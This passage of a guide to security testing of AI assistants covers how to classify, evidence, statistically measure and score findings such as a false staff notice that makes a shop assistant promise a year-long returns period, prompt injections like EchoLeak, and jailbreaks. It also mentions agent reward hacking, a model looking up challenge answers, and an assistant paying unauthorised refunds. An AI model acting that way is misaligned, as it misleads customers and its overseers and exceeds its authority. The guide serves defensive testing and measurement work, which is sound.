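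| Cisco's framework | The attacker's objective or the agent's own failure, then the technique | Far fewer categories to choose from | Harmful content, and whether an outsider influenced the agent |

Tags can restore some of what the last column lists. For example, an agent that someone redirected and one that went wrong unprompted can both produce an agency compromise, and a tag for the cause preserves Cisco's distinction between them. One label may not be enough even in Cisco's much larger scheme. Cisco classifies the Hugging Face breach as both excessive agency and *reward hacking*, in which an agent pursues the appearance of success instead of the task.

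Microsoft's June 2026 revision adds a failure mode for agents that reveal their tools, memory or approval rules. As with a leaked system prompt, the disclosure is a compromise only if the owner meant to keep the details private, and the owner may never have decided whether to. A tester could therefore leave it unclassified even if it made the rest of the attack possible. If the disclosure is part of an attack chain, the tester should list it as a step, along with the weakness it revealed.

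### Whether independent raters agree

No published study appears to test whether independent raters would sort findings into these five classes the same way. The closest evidence comes from other classification schemes. Researchers usually report agreement as Cohen's kappa, *κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)*, where *pₒ* is the share of cases on which two raters agree and *pₑ* is the share on which they would agree by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means the raters agreed no more often than expected by chance.

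Two researchers on Shifat's team labelled the 100 advisories separately and reached a kappa of 0.76 before they discussed their differences. Gwet's AC1, which estimates chance agreement differently, was 0.95. AC1 tends to be higher than kappa when most labels are the same, which probably explains the gap. Both raters were study authors with a detailed guideline, so two testers who had only read a list of class names would probably agree less often.

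Practice seems to help people classify findings consistently. *Demystifying LLM Supply Chain Vulnerabilities in the Wild* (2025) covers 597 vulnerabilities in the software around language models and labels root cause and impact separately. Two authors each labelled a tenth of the set, held a training session and then labelled another tenth. Their agreement, measured by kappa, rose to 0.91 on the second batch. These vulnerabilities came from public software, where a reader can often inspect the faulty code. A finding such as F2, which rests on what a model wrote in seven of 50 chats, may be harder to classify.

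Agreement also varies widely between categories. Lambros and Wilson had three language models sort 6,639 incidents, then compared samples with a human reviewer's judgement. The reviewer agreed with about 93 per cent of the models' labels for prompt injection and supply-chain risk. The figure was only 13 per cent for weaknesses in embeddings and the databases that store them, which the models confused with poisoned data, and 31 per cent for hidden context exposure. Attackers often expose hidden context to write a better injection, so many incidents involve both categories. Applying the same taxonomy to a separate set of 46 incidents involving AI agents reproduced only 26 per cent of the labels. The paper's kappa of about 0.20 measures agreement between the experts' ranking of risks and the incident data, not agreement between raters.

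These results suggest that the five classes will be hardest to apply where one loss regularly leads to another, as when a steered model takes an unauthorised action. More detailed rules may help, though perhaps not for people. Cisco tested this on harassment, hate speech and non-violent crime. Two leading language models disagreed on up to 66 conversations in 1,000 when they had a paragraph-long definition, and on fewer than three when they had a detailed rulebook. Three people who read the same rulebook of more than 300 lines agreed unanimously less often than three models did. Cisco concluded that the people relied on intuition because the rulebook was too long to remember. Models that agree can still all be wrong, and none of these categories concerns a security loss.

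The shop can run its own test by having two testers separately classify 40 old findings, using the four questions. Suppose they agree on 32, or 80 per cent, and would have agreed on 30 per cent by chance. Kappa is then (0.80 − 0.30) / (1 − 0.30), or about 0.71. The eight disagreements are more useful than the score. If six of them concern unauthorised edits to the stored prompt, the shop can write one rule about stored prompts and have the testers classify a new set of findings.

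## What evidence a finding needs when behaviour varies

Two testers who classify an old finding can rely only on its written record. For an open administration page, a log entry and a screenshot may be enough. F2 is harder to document because the false staff notice made the shop's assistant give a wrong returns period in only seven of 50 chats. A developer who tries the message once will probably see nothing wrong.

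### The minimum record

Allahbakhsh and colleagues list nine elements that a report of an AI penetration should contain. Assuming that the 50 comparison chats without the notice produced no false promises, the record for F2 might look like this.

| Element | Entry for F2 |
|---|---|
| Threat model | Anyone who can open the chat window, with no staff account |
| Operational objective | The assistant must not state a returns period longer than the one in the current policy |
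| Influence surface | The customer's message |
| Adversarial scenario | The message quotes a false staff notice, then asks about a kettle bought last spring |
| Induced behaviour | The assistant confirms that the customer has a year |
| Objective violation | The policy allows 30 days |
| Reproducibility evidence | 7 of 50 trials with the notice and 0 of 50 without it, plus the exact message, model version and settings |
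| Operational impact | A customer could use the reply to demand a late refund |
| Remediation guidance | Let ordinary code insert the returns period and check the reply |

If the system uses tools, the record should also include the permissions, the trace of calls, the authorisation checks and the downstream effects. If people act on the system's output, the record should also describe how the output shaped their decision.

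The most important evidence depends on the class of finding. A control-plane finding relies on the configuration change the tester made, an integrity finding on the stored item before and after the test, a confidentiality finding on a marker record, and an agency finding on the search for an approval for the action. A behavioural finding often leaves nothing behind when the chat ends, so it relies on the objective and the trial counts.

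*Securing the AI Agent* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) divides evidence into four kinds. *Signature* evidence is a pattern visible from outside, such as a server's version number. *Semantic* evidence comes from working out what code or text does, *behavioural* evidence from interacting with the running system, and *statistical* evidence from many trials. The paper considers an assessment valid only if its method can produce the kind of evidence the claim requires. A scanner can establish that the shop runs an old version of Langflow, but even repeated scans can't show whether the assistant pays unauthorised refunds.

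A scanner built at the Chinese company Tencent uses signatures that provide evidence of very different strength. It confirms some exposures by fetching a sensitive file and checking the contents. It infers others from a version number, and 87 of its 1,443 vulnerability rules fire as soon as it recognises the product. A tester who reports a result from the scanner should say which kind of match produced it.

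### What seven successes in 50 trials show

The 14 per cent in F2 is an estimate. In another 50 chats, the same message might work four times or eleven. A *95 per cent confidence interval* is a range of plausible true rates, calculated by a method that captures the true rate in about 95 of every 100 such tests. *Wilson's interval* is a good choice for small counts. If an attack succeeded in a share *p* of *n* trials, the interval runs between the two values of

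(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*),

where *z* is 1.96 for 95 per cent confidence. For F2, this gives about 7 to 26 per cent. Four times as many trials would halve the width, since 28 successes in 200 give about 10 to 19 per cent.

An attack that never succeeds in testing can still have a true success rate above zero. If that rate is *r*, the attack fails 50 times in a row with probability (1 − *r*)⁵⁰, which is 5 per cent when *r* is about 6 per cent, so 50 failures don't rule out a rate of about 6 per cent. Dividing three by the number of trials gives nearly the same figure. *Learning to Inject* (2026) reports Wilson intervals for its attacks on AI agents, and where an attack never succeeded in 144 trials, the upper limit was 2.6 per cent.

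Chance affects the comparison chats too. Of the 100 chats, 50 had the false notice, and all seven wrong answers came from those 50. If the notice had no effect, the chance of this would be about 1 in 160, so the notice is very probably the cause. The evidence is weaker for the refund, which the assistant paid in only one of 40 chats about a late parcel. The interval for the refund rate runs from 0.4 to 13 per cent.

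An attacker may need only one success. If each attempt works with probability *p* and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)*ᵏ*. At F2's rate of 14 per cent, the chance of at least one success in 20 attempts is about 95 per cent. Because that rate is uncertain, the chance could be as low as 76 per cent or above 99 per cent.

The threat model should therefore include an *attempt budget*, the number of tries the attacker can make. A customer could open 20 chats in an afternoon. If the shop blocked an account after three suspicious messages, and the customer couldn't open another, the chance of at least one success would fall to 36 per cent. Some attackers can make far more attempts. NIST describes a public competition in which more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack agents built on 13 models, or roughly 600 attempts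 per person. With 600 independent attempts, an attack that works once in 200 tries would have about a 95 per cent chance of succeeding at least once.

There is no settled standard for how many trials a finding needs. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* notes that consistent practices for valid and reproducible AI evaluation are only beginning to emerge. NAAIMES (2026), an international best-practice document, does not cover adversarial testing or the evaluation of agents. In *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), government AI institutes from several countries tried each hacking task ten times and found that uncertainty about the success rate fell little after the fifth trial. But that result is an average over dozens of tasks. Five trials would be too few for a single finding such as F2, because an attack with a 14 per cent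 success rate has a 47 per cent chance of failing all five.

### When attempts are not independent

The formula for repeated attempts can badly overstate the attacker's chances. Suppose an attacker has written 100 messages, of which 14 always work and 86 never do. A message picked at random has a 14 per cent chance of working, and sending it 20 times doesn't change that. Sending 20 different messages raises the chance that at least one works to about 97 per cent.

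*Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (2026) reports measurements from a small, 1.5-billion-parameter model that was asked to summarise text containing a planted tool request. Attempts with different prompts were close to independent, and the estimated chance of at least one success in ten attempts was 99.6 per cent. The estimate was 93.6 per cent when the attacker sent the same prompt each time. The difference would probably be larger for a model that resists most prompts completely but is weak against a few.

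Averages can hide such differences. NIST recommends repeated attempts as a more realistic test of whether attackers can hijack an agent, and recommends examining the results for each task. Weights & Biases' *US AISI's findings on agent hijacking evaluations* reports that repetition raised the average success rate in NIST's experiments from 57 to 80 per cent. If every attack had a 57 per cent chance of success on each try, two independent attempts would be enough to exceed 80 per cent. The average probably combined attacks that nearly always worked with others that nearly always failed.

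A confidence interval for a test with several messages has to account for the fact that repeated calls with the same message can give related results. *Decision Hijacking* (2026) tested attacks on a model that chooses from a fixed list of actions. It calculated its intervals by resampling whole attacker goals and user contexts instead of single calls, because calls with the same goal are not independent evidence.

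Trials can also influence one another. A semantic cache might return the first answer 50 times, or the assistant might save a note about the first attempt and use it in the second. AISI's agents reused accounts that earlier agents had left behind. *I Think, Therefore I Attack* (2026) prevented this by starting each of its 1,200 runs in a new container, an isolated copy of the software environment.

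### Reporting the best of many attacks

Testers usually try many messages before they find one that works well, and this can inflate the reported success rate. Suppose a tester sends 20 different messages 50 times each, and every message has a true success rate of 5 per cent. There is a better than even chance that at least one message will succeed six or more times by luck. If the tester reports only that message, the reported rate will be at least 12 per cent. To avoid this, the tester can use the first round to choose a message, then send it in 50 new chats and report the rate from those. The tester should also report how many messages they tried.

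A second distortion comes from counting several attempts as one. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) examines a published comparison in which one jailbreak method scored 89 per cent and another 31. The first method generated 392 responses to each harmful request and submitted the most promising one for judging, whereas the second generated only one. A request that works 1 per cent of the time has a 98 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in 392 independent tries, so the two scores don't show which method is better.

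They also sent 160 supposedly harmful requests to Llama 2 7B Chat without any jailbreak. They tried each request 50 times at a very high randomness setting, and 83 per cent of the requests produced at least one response that counted as a success. An earlier study had tried the same requests once each on the same model and reported 31 per cent. F2's record should therefore state that its 14 per cent is a share of chats, each with one attempt.

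### What to hold fixed and write down

For every trial, Allahbakhsh and colleagues would record the versions of the model and system prompt, the sampling settings, the retrieval state, the tool permissions, the input, the output, any tool calls and the final state of the workflow. If the assistant has a memory, the tester should save a copy too. Without these details, a developer who gets a different result can't tell whether the finding was wrong or the system has changed.

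A supplier may update a model during a test. *Decision Hijacking* required one exact model version, treated any mismatch as a failure and logged every request and response. It also mixed the conditions during repeated calls. The shop's tester can likewise alternate chats with and without the false notice, so that an update partway through affects both groups about equally.

The main sampling setting is *temperature*, which controls how much randomness goes into the choice of each token. When Seah and colleagues tested two models on hacking tasks, one did worse at temperatures above 0.85, while the other was less sensitive to temperature. They suspect this was because the second model's other settings excluded unlikely tokens. A record that gives only the temperature may therefore be incomplete.

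Setting the temperature to zero doesn't guarantee identical answers. *Towards Reproducible LLM Evaluation* (Blackwell, Barry and Cohn, 2024) reports that some models' answers still vary at temperature zero, even with a fixed random seed. In any case, the shop's customers use the live settings, so those are the ones to test.

The record must also state which safeguards were on, because a rate measured with them off, as in AISI's tests, doesn't describe the live product. If the shop filters customers' messages, the tester can run F2 with the filter on and off. The rate with the filter on shows what customers can do today, and the rate with it off shows how much the shop depends on the filter.

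### How automated judges err

A fixed check is the best way to count successes, where one exists. The payment record shows whether each trial in F5 succeeded, and the marker code does the same for many trials in F4. For F2, a program can search the reply for any returns period longer than 30 days, though it might also count a reply that mentions a one-year period only to reject it. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) used fixed checks for attacks with a clear sign of success, such as a reply in the wrong language, and a language model as judge for the rest. It also ran the target model on clean documents to measure how often the same behaviour appeared without an attack, and subtracted that rate.

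A fixed check can count a correct answer as a success even when it is weak evidence of the skill being tested. NIST reviewed transcripts of hacking challenges and found that GPT-5 had sometimes solved them by looking up the answers online.

Language models are useful as judges when success can be worded in too many ways for a fixed check. Seah and colleagues measured how often such judges disagree with people. In the part of their exercise on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, two models acted as agents on 156 tasks in each of nine languages. Some tasks were openly malicious, some contained planted instructions, and others were innocent but easy to handle unsafely. Two other models and human annotators then read each agent's full sequence of tool calls for each task and marked it pass or fail.

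Depending on the language, one judge disagreed with the human annotators on 15 to 36 per cent of the tasks, and the other on 23 to 41 per cent. The judges were generally more lenient. In one task, the user asked the agent to transfer money from stolen accounts, and the judges classed the request as harmless. In other tasks, an agent began a malicious task and then paused to ask for clarification. The annotators counted that as a failure because the agent had partly complied, while some judges passed it because the agent hadn't finished. One judge recorded an outright refusal even though it had noted that the agent had begun the task.

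Human labels are also imperfect, because annotators sometimes disagreed about whether the same behaviour was harmful. The exercise ran each combination of model and language only once. In Mandarin Chinese, both judges were stricter than the human annotators, so they weren't lenient in every language.

Judges can also err in the attacker's favour. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compares judge models with human labels for more than 6,000 responses to jailbreak attempts. The judges' accuracy was often close to chance, and attacks that generated many responses benefited because each response gave the judge another opportunity to mark a harmless answer as harmful. However, people labelled only responses that another automated judge had already marked as harmful, so the sample was unusually difficult to judge and excluded any successful attacks that the first judge missed.

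Chouldechova and colleagues give a formula for the effect of these errors. If *α* is the true success rate, *t* the share of real successes that the judge correctly counts and *f* the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes, the expected measured rate is *tα* + *f*(1 − *α*). Suppose a judge correctly counts 90 per cent of F2's successes and wrongly counts 5 per cent of its failures as successes. A true rate of 14 per cent would then be measured as about 17 per cent. After a perfect repair, the measured rate would still be 5 per cent, and the shop might waste weeks looking for a fault that no longer exists.

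The shop can estimate *t* and *f* by having people label a sample of the replies that the judge marked as successes and a sample of those it didn't, then calculate the true rate as (measured rate − *f*) / (*t* − *f*). *A Coin Flip for Safety* proposes a simpler correction, which multiplies the measured rate by the share of the judge's successes that are real. In this example, it gives 12.6 per cent, which is slightly too low because it leaves out the successes that the judge missed. The error rates should come from the shop's own replies, because a judge may be more accurate on one model or attack than on another. For 100 short chats, reading them all is probably easier. *I Think, Therefore I Attack* reports a manual review of all 1,200 of its transcripts.

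### Retesting after a repair

For F1, one failed attempt to change the settings from the original address is good evidence that the shop has closed that route. F2 needs a new series of trials under the recorded conditions. If the repair had no effect, the original message would fail 50 times in a row in only about one in 2,000 tests, so 50 failures show that something has changed. A drop from seven successes to three is much weaker evidence, because if the true rate had not changed, the ten successes would still split at least that favourably about one time in six.

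An improvement after a repair may not be due to the repair. If the supplier released a new model in the same week, the tester should also run the unrepaired configuration on the new model. If the unrepaired configuration also resists the message, the improvement came at least partly from the model, and another update could remove it.

Blocking the original message doesn't remove the weakness that made it work. *IterInject* (2026) tests a tool that rewrites a planted instruction after each failure, using feedback from the previous attempt. Across four models, the tool succeeded in 635 cases, 616 of them only after it had revised the first version, so a test that used only the first versions would have found 19. The models had not just been repaired, so these results don't predict how often a repaired assistant will fail, but they show that a fixed list of prompts may find few of the attacks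 that work. NIST also concludes that evaluations need to adapt, because testers can find new weaknesses in systems that resist known attacks.

The tester should therefore learn how the repair works, write new messages to get around it, and make at least as many attempts as the attacker can. Withholding some of the messages from the developers also helps, because developers who see them all might tune a filter to recognise those and little else. Testers should be especially sceptical of a repair that adds an instruction to the system prompt to ignore such messages. In *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component*, adding a guardrail of this kind reduced the chance of at least one success in ten attempts from 99.6 to 99.4 per cent.

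If ordinary code now checks the returns period, the tester can give that code invented replies, without using the model, that promise a year, 12 months, 365 days or "until next spring", and see whether it blocks them all. If it does, that is stronger evidence than a run of failed attacks, because the code has to stop a false promise whatever message produced it. The tester still needs to try the complete system, in case some replies reach customers without passing through the check.

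The number of trials in the retest depends on what the shop wants to claim. To show with 95 per cent confidence that a message works less than 1 per cent of the time, the tester needs about 300 trials without a success. Spreading those trials over 30 different messages would support that claim only about their average success rate. Each message would have just ten trials, and even if all ten failed, its success rate could still be as high as about 26 per cent at the same confidence level.

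The shop should keep the messages and the test settings after it closes the finding, and rerun the test whenever it changes the model, the system prompt, the retrieval code or the assistant's permissions. If the false notice works again, the tester should reopen F2 with the new counts beside the old ones.

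## How severity scoring systems treat AI findings

The record for F2 shows that a false staff notice worked in seven of 50 chats. It doesn't show how serious that is compared with an open administration page or a leaked order, so testers usually add a severity score. The most common scoring system for software flaws is CVSS, which was used to score the flaws in Langflow, OpenClaw and Ray. CVSS suits attacks that break into a program and give the same result every time. Several organisations have written alternatives for AI systems, but a finding rated as critical under one alternative may be out of scope under another.

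### What CVSS measures

A CVSS assessor rates a vulnerability on a set of *metrics*, such as how the attacker reaches it and what they could damage. The *CVSS v3.1 Specification Document* from FIRST, the association of incident-response teams that maintains CVSS, divides the metrics into three groups. *Base* metrics describe the vulnerability itself and assume a reasonable worst case across deployments. *Temporal* metrics cover things that change, such as whether attack code is available. *Environmental* metrics adjust the result to one organisation's systems, including any existing protections. The vulnerable product's maintainer, or someone scoring on its behalf, usually sets the base score.

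FIRST published CVSS version 4.0 in 2023, partly to discourage people from relying on the base score alone. *Threat* metrics replaced the temporal ones, and each score's name now shows which metric groups it includes. According to FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System Version 4.0*, CVSS-B uses only base metrics, CVSS-BT adds threat metrics, CVSS-BE adds environmental metrics, and CVSS-BTE uses all three. FIRST's *CVSS v4.0 User Guide* (2023) warns that a base score measures severity and that nobody should use it alone to assess risk.

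Version 3.1 also had a *Scope* metric, which recorded whether an attack did damage beyond the vulnerable component. Tenable's *CVSSv4 is Coming* reports that users found it confusing and hard to measure. In version 4.0, the assessor instead rates the loss of confidentiality, integrity and availability twice, once for the *vulnerable system* and once for any *subsequent systems* affected. FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System* includes harm to human safety among these downstream impacts.

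CVSS 3.1 is much easier to work through by hand than version 4.0, which has no short formula and takes its scores from a lookup table based on experts' comparisons of vulnerabilities.

### Scoring F4 by hand

In F4, the shop's assistant gives one customer details of another customer's order. Suppose an assessor decides that the attack comes over the network, has low complexity, and needs no privileges and no help from another user. They also rate the confidentiality loss as high and the scope as unchanged, and see no loss of integrity or availability.

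Each of these ratings has a fixed weight. For a finding with unchanged scope, NIST's *CVSS v3.1 Equations* combines the weights like this:

Impact = 6.42 × [1 − (1 − *C*)(1 − *I*)(1 − *A*)]

Exploitability = 8.22 × *AV* × *AC* × *PR* × *UI*

Base score = Impact + Exploitability, capped at 10 and rounded up to one decimal place

*C*, *I* and *A* are the losses of confidentiality, integrity and availability. A high loss has a weight of 0.56 and no loss has a weight of 0, so the impact is 6.42 × 0.56, or about 3.60. *AV* is the attack vector (0.85 for a network), *AC* the attack complexity (0.77 for low), *PR* the privileges required (0.85 for none) and *UI* the user interaction (0.85 for none). Exploitability is therefore 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85, or about 3.89. The total is 7.48, which rounds up to 7.5 and falls within the CVSS range for High, 7.0 to 8.9.

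Another careful assessor could disagree with almost any of these ratings.

| Change to one rating | Reason for the change | F4's score |
|---|---|---|
| No change | | 7.5 (High) |
| Low privileges required | The attacker needs a customer account | 6.5 (Medium) |
| High attack complexity | Only 12 of 20 chats revealed anything | 5.9 (Medium) |
| Low confidentiality loss | Each reply reveals one order, not the whole database | 5.3 (Medium) |
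| Changed scope | The order database is separate from the assistant | 8.6 (High) |

EchoLeak, the email attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, scores 9.3 in Lutra Security's entry and 7.5 in Aqua Security's, probably because two assessors rated the flaw differently. The ratings assumed for F4 also give 7.5. Changing the scope rating and adding a low loss of integrity raises that score to 9.3. Other combinations also produce 9.3, so the scores alone don't show what the assessors disagreed about.

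CVSS version 3.1 allows 2,592 combinations of base ratings but at most 101 different scores. A report should therefore print the ratings beside the score, so that readers can dispute a specific rating instead of the overall score.

### Complexity, interaction and scope in an AI system

Attack complexity is hard to rate when an attack works only some of the time. In version 3.1, complexity is high if success depends on conditions beyond the attacker's control. The randomness in a model's answers is such a condition, but the customer in F2 can overcome it by resending the message, which takes a few seconds. If the assessor treats the false returns advice as a low loss of integrity, F2 scores 5.3 (Medium) with low complexity and 3.7 (Low) with high complexity.

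Version 4.0 moves this problem to a new metric called *Attack Requirements*, which covers attacks that may need several attempts to succeed. The wording fits F2 well. But its only ratings are "none" and "present", so an attack that works half the time gets the same rating as one that works once in 1,000 attempts.

It is unclear how to score user interaction when an assistant reads the attacker's text on its own. The metric covers only human users other than the attacker, so an agent that opens a malicious email doesn't count. The employee in EchoLeak had to ask Copilot a question, but she didn't click on anything or know that the email mattered. CVSS 3.1 offers only "none" and "required", and choosing "required" would lower a score of 7.5 to 6.5. Version 4.0 separates *passive* interaction from *active* interaction. Tenable gives a routine login as an example of passive interaction and deliberately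 disabling a security feature as an example of active interaction. Asking Copilot a work question is closer to passive interaction.

Scope depends on where the assessor draws the edge of the system. An unauthorised payment happens inside the vulnerable system if the shop's assistant includes its refund tool, but it is a downstream impact if the payment service is a separate system. Version 4.0 makes the assessor record this boundary, but the report still needs a diagram or a sentence showing which components belong to the assistant.

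These difficulties affect the five classes unequally. CVSS handles control-plane compromise well, because an open administration page resembles the flaws it was designed for. It also handles most confidentiality findings and changes to stored data. It fits behavioural findings poorly. If an assessor decides that false returns advice damages no data, they have to record no impact, and F2 then scores 0.0 however much money the shop loses. CVSS also has no metric for whether anyone authorised an action, which is the main feature of an agency finding. An unprompted action has no attacker either, so the assessor has no sensible value to enter for the attack vector or the privileges required.

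FIRST can reasonably reply that the base score was never meant to capture all of this, and that the other metrics are there to add context. Lakera's *Why We Need OWASP's AIVSS* objects that CVSS struggles even with ordinary software when one weakness makes another exploitable, and that its scores vary with the analyst. Lakera has a commercial interest in this argument because it sells security for AI systems, but the range of scores for F4 supports its point about analysts.

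### OWASP's score for agents

OWASP's AI Vulnerability Scoring System, or AIVSS, starts from a CVSS score and raises it according to what the agent can do. Spektion, a security company, describes it as early-stage and puts it at version 0.8 as of mid-2026. OWASP gives the example of an SQL injection flaw with a CVSS score of 8.0, which is dangerous in a passive reporting tool but catastrophic in an agent that can read the database, interpret the results and email them to a competitor.

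The assessor scores each of ten factors 0, 0.5 or 1. The right-hand column below shows OWASP's ratings for one of its examples, in which an attacker gradually shifts a long-running assistant's goal until the assistant gives inaccurate results.

| Factor | What earns a full point | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | The agent acts in production or critical systems without human approval | 0.5 |
| Tools | It has broad, high-authority tools | 0 |
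| Language | Natural-language prompts directly drive its planning and tool use | 1 |
| Context | Broad signals from its surroundings drive its decisions | 1 |
| Non-determinism | Its results vary widely and its guardrails are weak | 1 |
| Opacity | Nobody can trace why it took an action | 1 |
| Persistence | Its memory lasts across sessions | 1 |
| Identity | It can take on new roles while running | 0 |
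| Multi-agent | It coordinates with other agents in complex ways | 0 |
| Self-modification | It can alter its tools or control flow, or write and run code | 1 |

If *B* is the CVSS version 4.0 score and *F* is the sum of the factors, the formula is:

AIVSS = [*B* + (10 − *B*) × (*F*/10) × *T*] × *M*

*T* reflects how far the attack has developed. It is 1.00 if attackers already use it, 0.97 if a working demonstration exists and 0.50 if the attack is only theoretical. *M* reflects the owner's protections. It is 1.00 if they are weak or absent, 0.83 if they are partial and 0.67 if they are strong and tested. OWASP tells assessors to use 0.97 for *T* and 1.00 for *M* unless they have a reason not to.

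In the example, *B* is 2.1 and *F* is 6.5. The agent's capabilities add 7.9 × 0.65 × 0.97, or about 4.98, so the final score is 7.1, which raises the flaw's severity from Low under CVSS to High.

OWASP's scoring system gives behavioural and agency findings far more weight than CVSS does. It also raises the score for poisoned memory, an integrity problem. In OWASP's example, an employee corrupts the database behind a public-relations agent, and the score rises from 5.8 to 8.9. The system adds little for an exposed control plane, because such flaws usually start near 10. An agent's unprompted action is still difficult to score, because the assessor needs a CVSS score to start from.

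OWASP argues that a large increase also shows what to fix first. If most of the score comes from the agent's autonomy, tools or memory, the owner should restrict those before working on the original flaw. This makes sense for F5, where limiting the refund tool would help more than another attempt to make the model less likely to accept customers' claims.

Two ratings in OWASP's example are questionable. The example gives a full point for self-modification because the assistant updated its own goal, but the published criteria reserve a full point for agents that can change their tools or control flow, or run code. An assessor who gave half a point would get a score of 6.7, which is Medium. The example also rates user interaction as active because the attacker has to talk to the assistant, but CVSS uses that metric only for people other than the attacker. Correcting this would raise the base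 score.

AIVSS also clusters findings at the top of the scale. CVSS spreads OWASP's ten examples across all four bands: three Critical, three High, three Medium and one Low. Under AIVSS, seven are Critical and three are High. With *F* at 7.5 and the default settings, even a flaw with a CVSS score close to zero gets 7.3. OWASP tells readers to ignore decimal differences within a band, so a company that followed its advice would treat the seven Critical findings as equally severe.

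Some of the increase may come from counting the same fact twice. In OWASP's example of tool misuse, the assessor rates the damage to subsequent systems as high because the agent is connected to internal development tools, then gives the agent full points for its tools and its links to other agents. In another example, by contrast, a water-treatment agent shuts off a city's supply, but the assessor records no impact on subsequent systems. This leaves the CVSS score at 6.9, and the agent factors raise it to 9.2. A fuller CVSS rating might already have captured part of that harm.

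OWASP describes 0.67, the value for strong protections, as provisional until organisations report how well protections work in practice. It also warns against averaging scores, because the step from 5 to 6 needn't mean the same increase in harm as the step from 9 to 10. With strong protections, the tool-misuse example would have an AIVSS score of 6.6, below its CVSS score of 9.4, which makes OWASP's claim that the CVSS score acts as a floor hard to defend.

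### Microsoft's four labels

Microsoft's severity scale for AI systems describes common types of attack and labels each one Critical, Important, Moderate or Low, without calculating a score. Microsoft's *Updating our Vulnerability Severity Classification for AI Systems* (2023) presents the scale as a common framework for outside researchers and the company's engineers to discuss the impact of a report. Readers can check the reason for a label in one line of a table, which is much easier than checking a score based on ten factors.

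An attack like EchoLeak would be Critical, because it steals another user's data without a click. The label has no exact CVSS equivalent. Tripwire's *Understanding Microsoft's CVSS v3.1 Ratings and Severity Scores* compared Microsoft's labels with a few example vulnerabilities and put Critical at 9.6 and above. By that rough conversion, both of EchoLeak's published scores would be too low for Critical.

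Confidentiality receives the most detailed treatment. Several ratings depend on how sensitive the information is, as defined by the data classes in Microsoft's separate scale for online services. Working out that a confidential record was in the training data is rated Moderate, reconstructing the record is Important, and copying a confidential model through its answers is Critical. These ratings apply only if the attacker can be confident enough in the result. A leaked system prompt is out of scope, whatever it contains.

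However, the attack method can affect a finding's severity as much as what is lost. If an attacker uses a crafted prompt to make a model reveal another user's confidential input, the finding is rated Important. If the attacker obtains the same text through a prompt injection that needs no click, it may be rated Critical. A report that classifies findings by the property lost would put both under confidentiality compromise, and the effect on the user whose input leaked would be similar.

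For integrity, the scale covers poisoned training data and tampering with the training process. Microsoft rates these Critical if the model makes decisions about other users or shows them its output, and Low if only the attacker is affected. Microsoft's ordinary definitions of tampering cover changes to the weights after training. They would probably also cover F3, because a help article in a retrieval index isn't training data, and F1, because it is an ordinary infrastructure flaw.

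F2 would get no severity label, because Microsoft treats manipulated output as a content issue. That may work for a company with a separate process for harmful content, but it works less well for the security-operations assistant, whose misleading summary could hide a real intrusion. F5 also fits poorly, because Microsoft's table covers privileged actions "on behalf of another user", which describes a hijacked victim better than a customer who persuades the shop's own assistant to pay him. The table has no row for an agent that exceeds its authority without an attacker. Microsoft says the list may be incomplete and that it can classify other vulnerabilities at its discretion.

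### Scales for jailbreaks

A dispute over Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, shows why companies want a shared scale for jailbreaks. CNAS (2026), a US think tank, reports that within days of the release, officials heard that researchers at Amazon and other companies had jailbroken the model and could extract information useful for cyberattacks. The Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using it, and Anthropic cut off public access. Anthropic called the problem "a potential narrow, non-universal jailbreak", but its severity remained contested.

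When Anthropic restored access to Fable 5, it announced in *Redeploying Fable 5* that it was developing a severity framework with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* describes the framework as explicitly modelled on CVSS. Anthropic later published a draft, Cyber Jailbreak Severity, and launched a HackerOne programme where researchers can report possible cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5. The draft has levels from 0 to 4 but doesn't attach payments to them.

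Assessors score a jailbreak on four axes and add the results:

- *Capability gain* is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools they already have.
- *Breadth* is how many different targets or types of attack it works on.
- *Ease of weaponisation* is how little effort and skill it takes to turn the technique into a working attack.
- *Discoverability* is how easily an attacker could obtain the technique.

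If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is level 0. Otherwise the total gives a provisional level, which assessors may raise but not lower. They might raise it if the jailbreak produced an unusually dangerous result, had no near-term fix, or combined with another open finding to do more damage. Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below it.

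The scale measures a jailbreak's danger relative to what attackers can already do, so its severity can fall over time. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a flaw in a widely used Java logging library that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that made a model find Log4Shell at that time would have been serious, assuming no other tool could find it. Today every scanner detects it, so the same behaviour gives attackers no new capability and is rated level 0. A CVSS base score, by contrast, is supposed to stay constant.

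The framework is a good way to judge a jailbreak that helps hackers, but it covers only a small part of behavioural compromise. F2 would be at level 0 because false advice about returns gives nobody a new way to attack computers. The scale isn't designed for the other four classes. The discoverability score also depends partly on the reporter, since a technique scores 0 if it takes months of specialist work or if a trusted researcher keeps it confidential. If the researcher published the technique, its severity could rise even though the model hadn't changed. The rule against lowering a provisional level makes it harder for a developer to play down an embarrassing report, but it also prevents correction of an original score that was too high. Anthropic calls the framework an early draft and has asked for criticism.

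*Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (Dheekonda, Pearce and Landers, 2026) describes a platform from the security company Dreadnode that rates the severity of findings automatically. The platform combines a *jailbreak score* with the category of the attacker's goal. The score runs from 0 to 1 and measures how completely the target complied. Each of the 15 categories has a maximum severity. Credential leaks, tool misuse and the extraction of personal information can reach Critical, while general jailbreaks and breaches of content policy can reach only High.

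| Jailbreak score | Goal that can reach Critical | Goal that can reach High |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 or more | Critical | High |
| 0.7 to below 0.9 | High | Medium |
| 0.5 to below 0.7 | Medium | Medium |
| 0.3 to below 0.5 | Low | Low |
| Below 0.3 | Info | Info |

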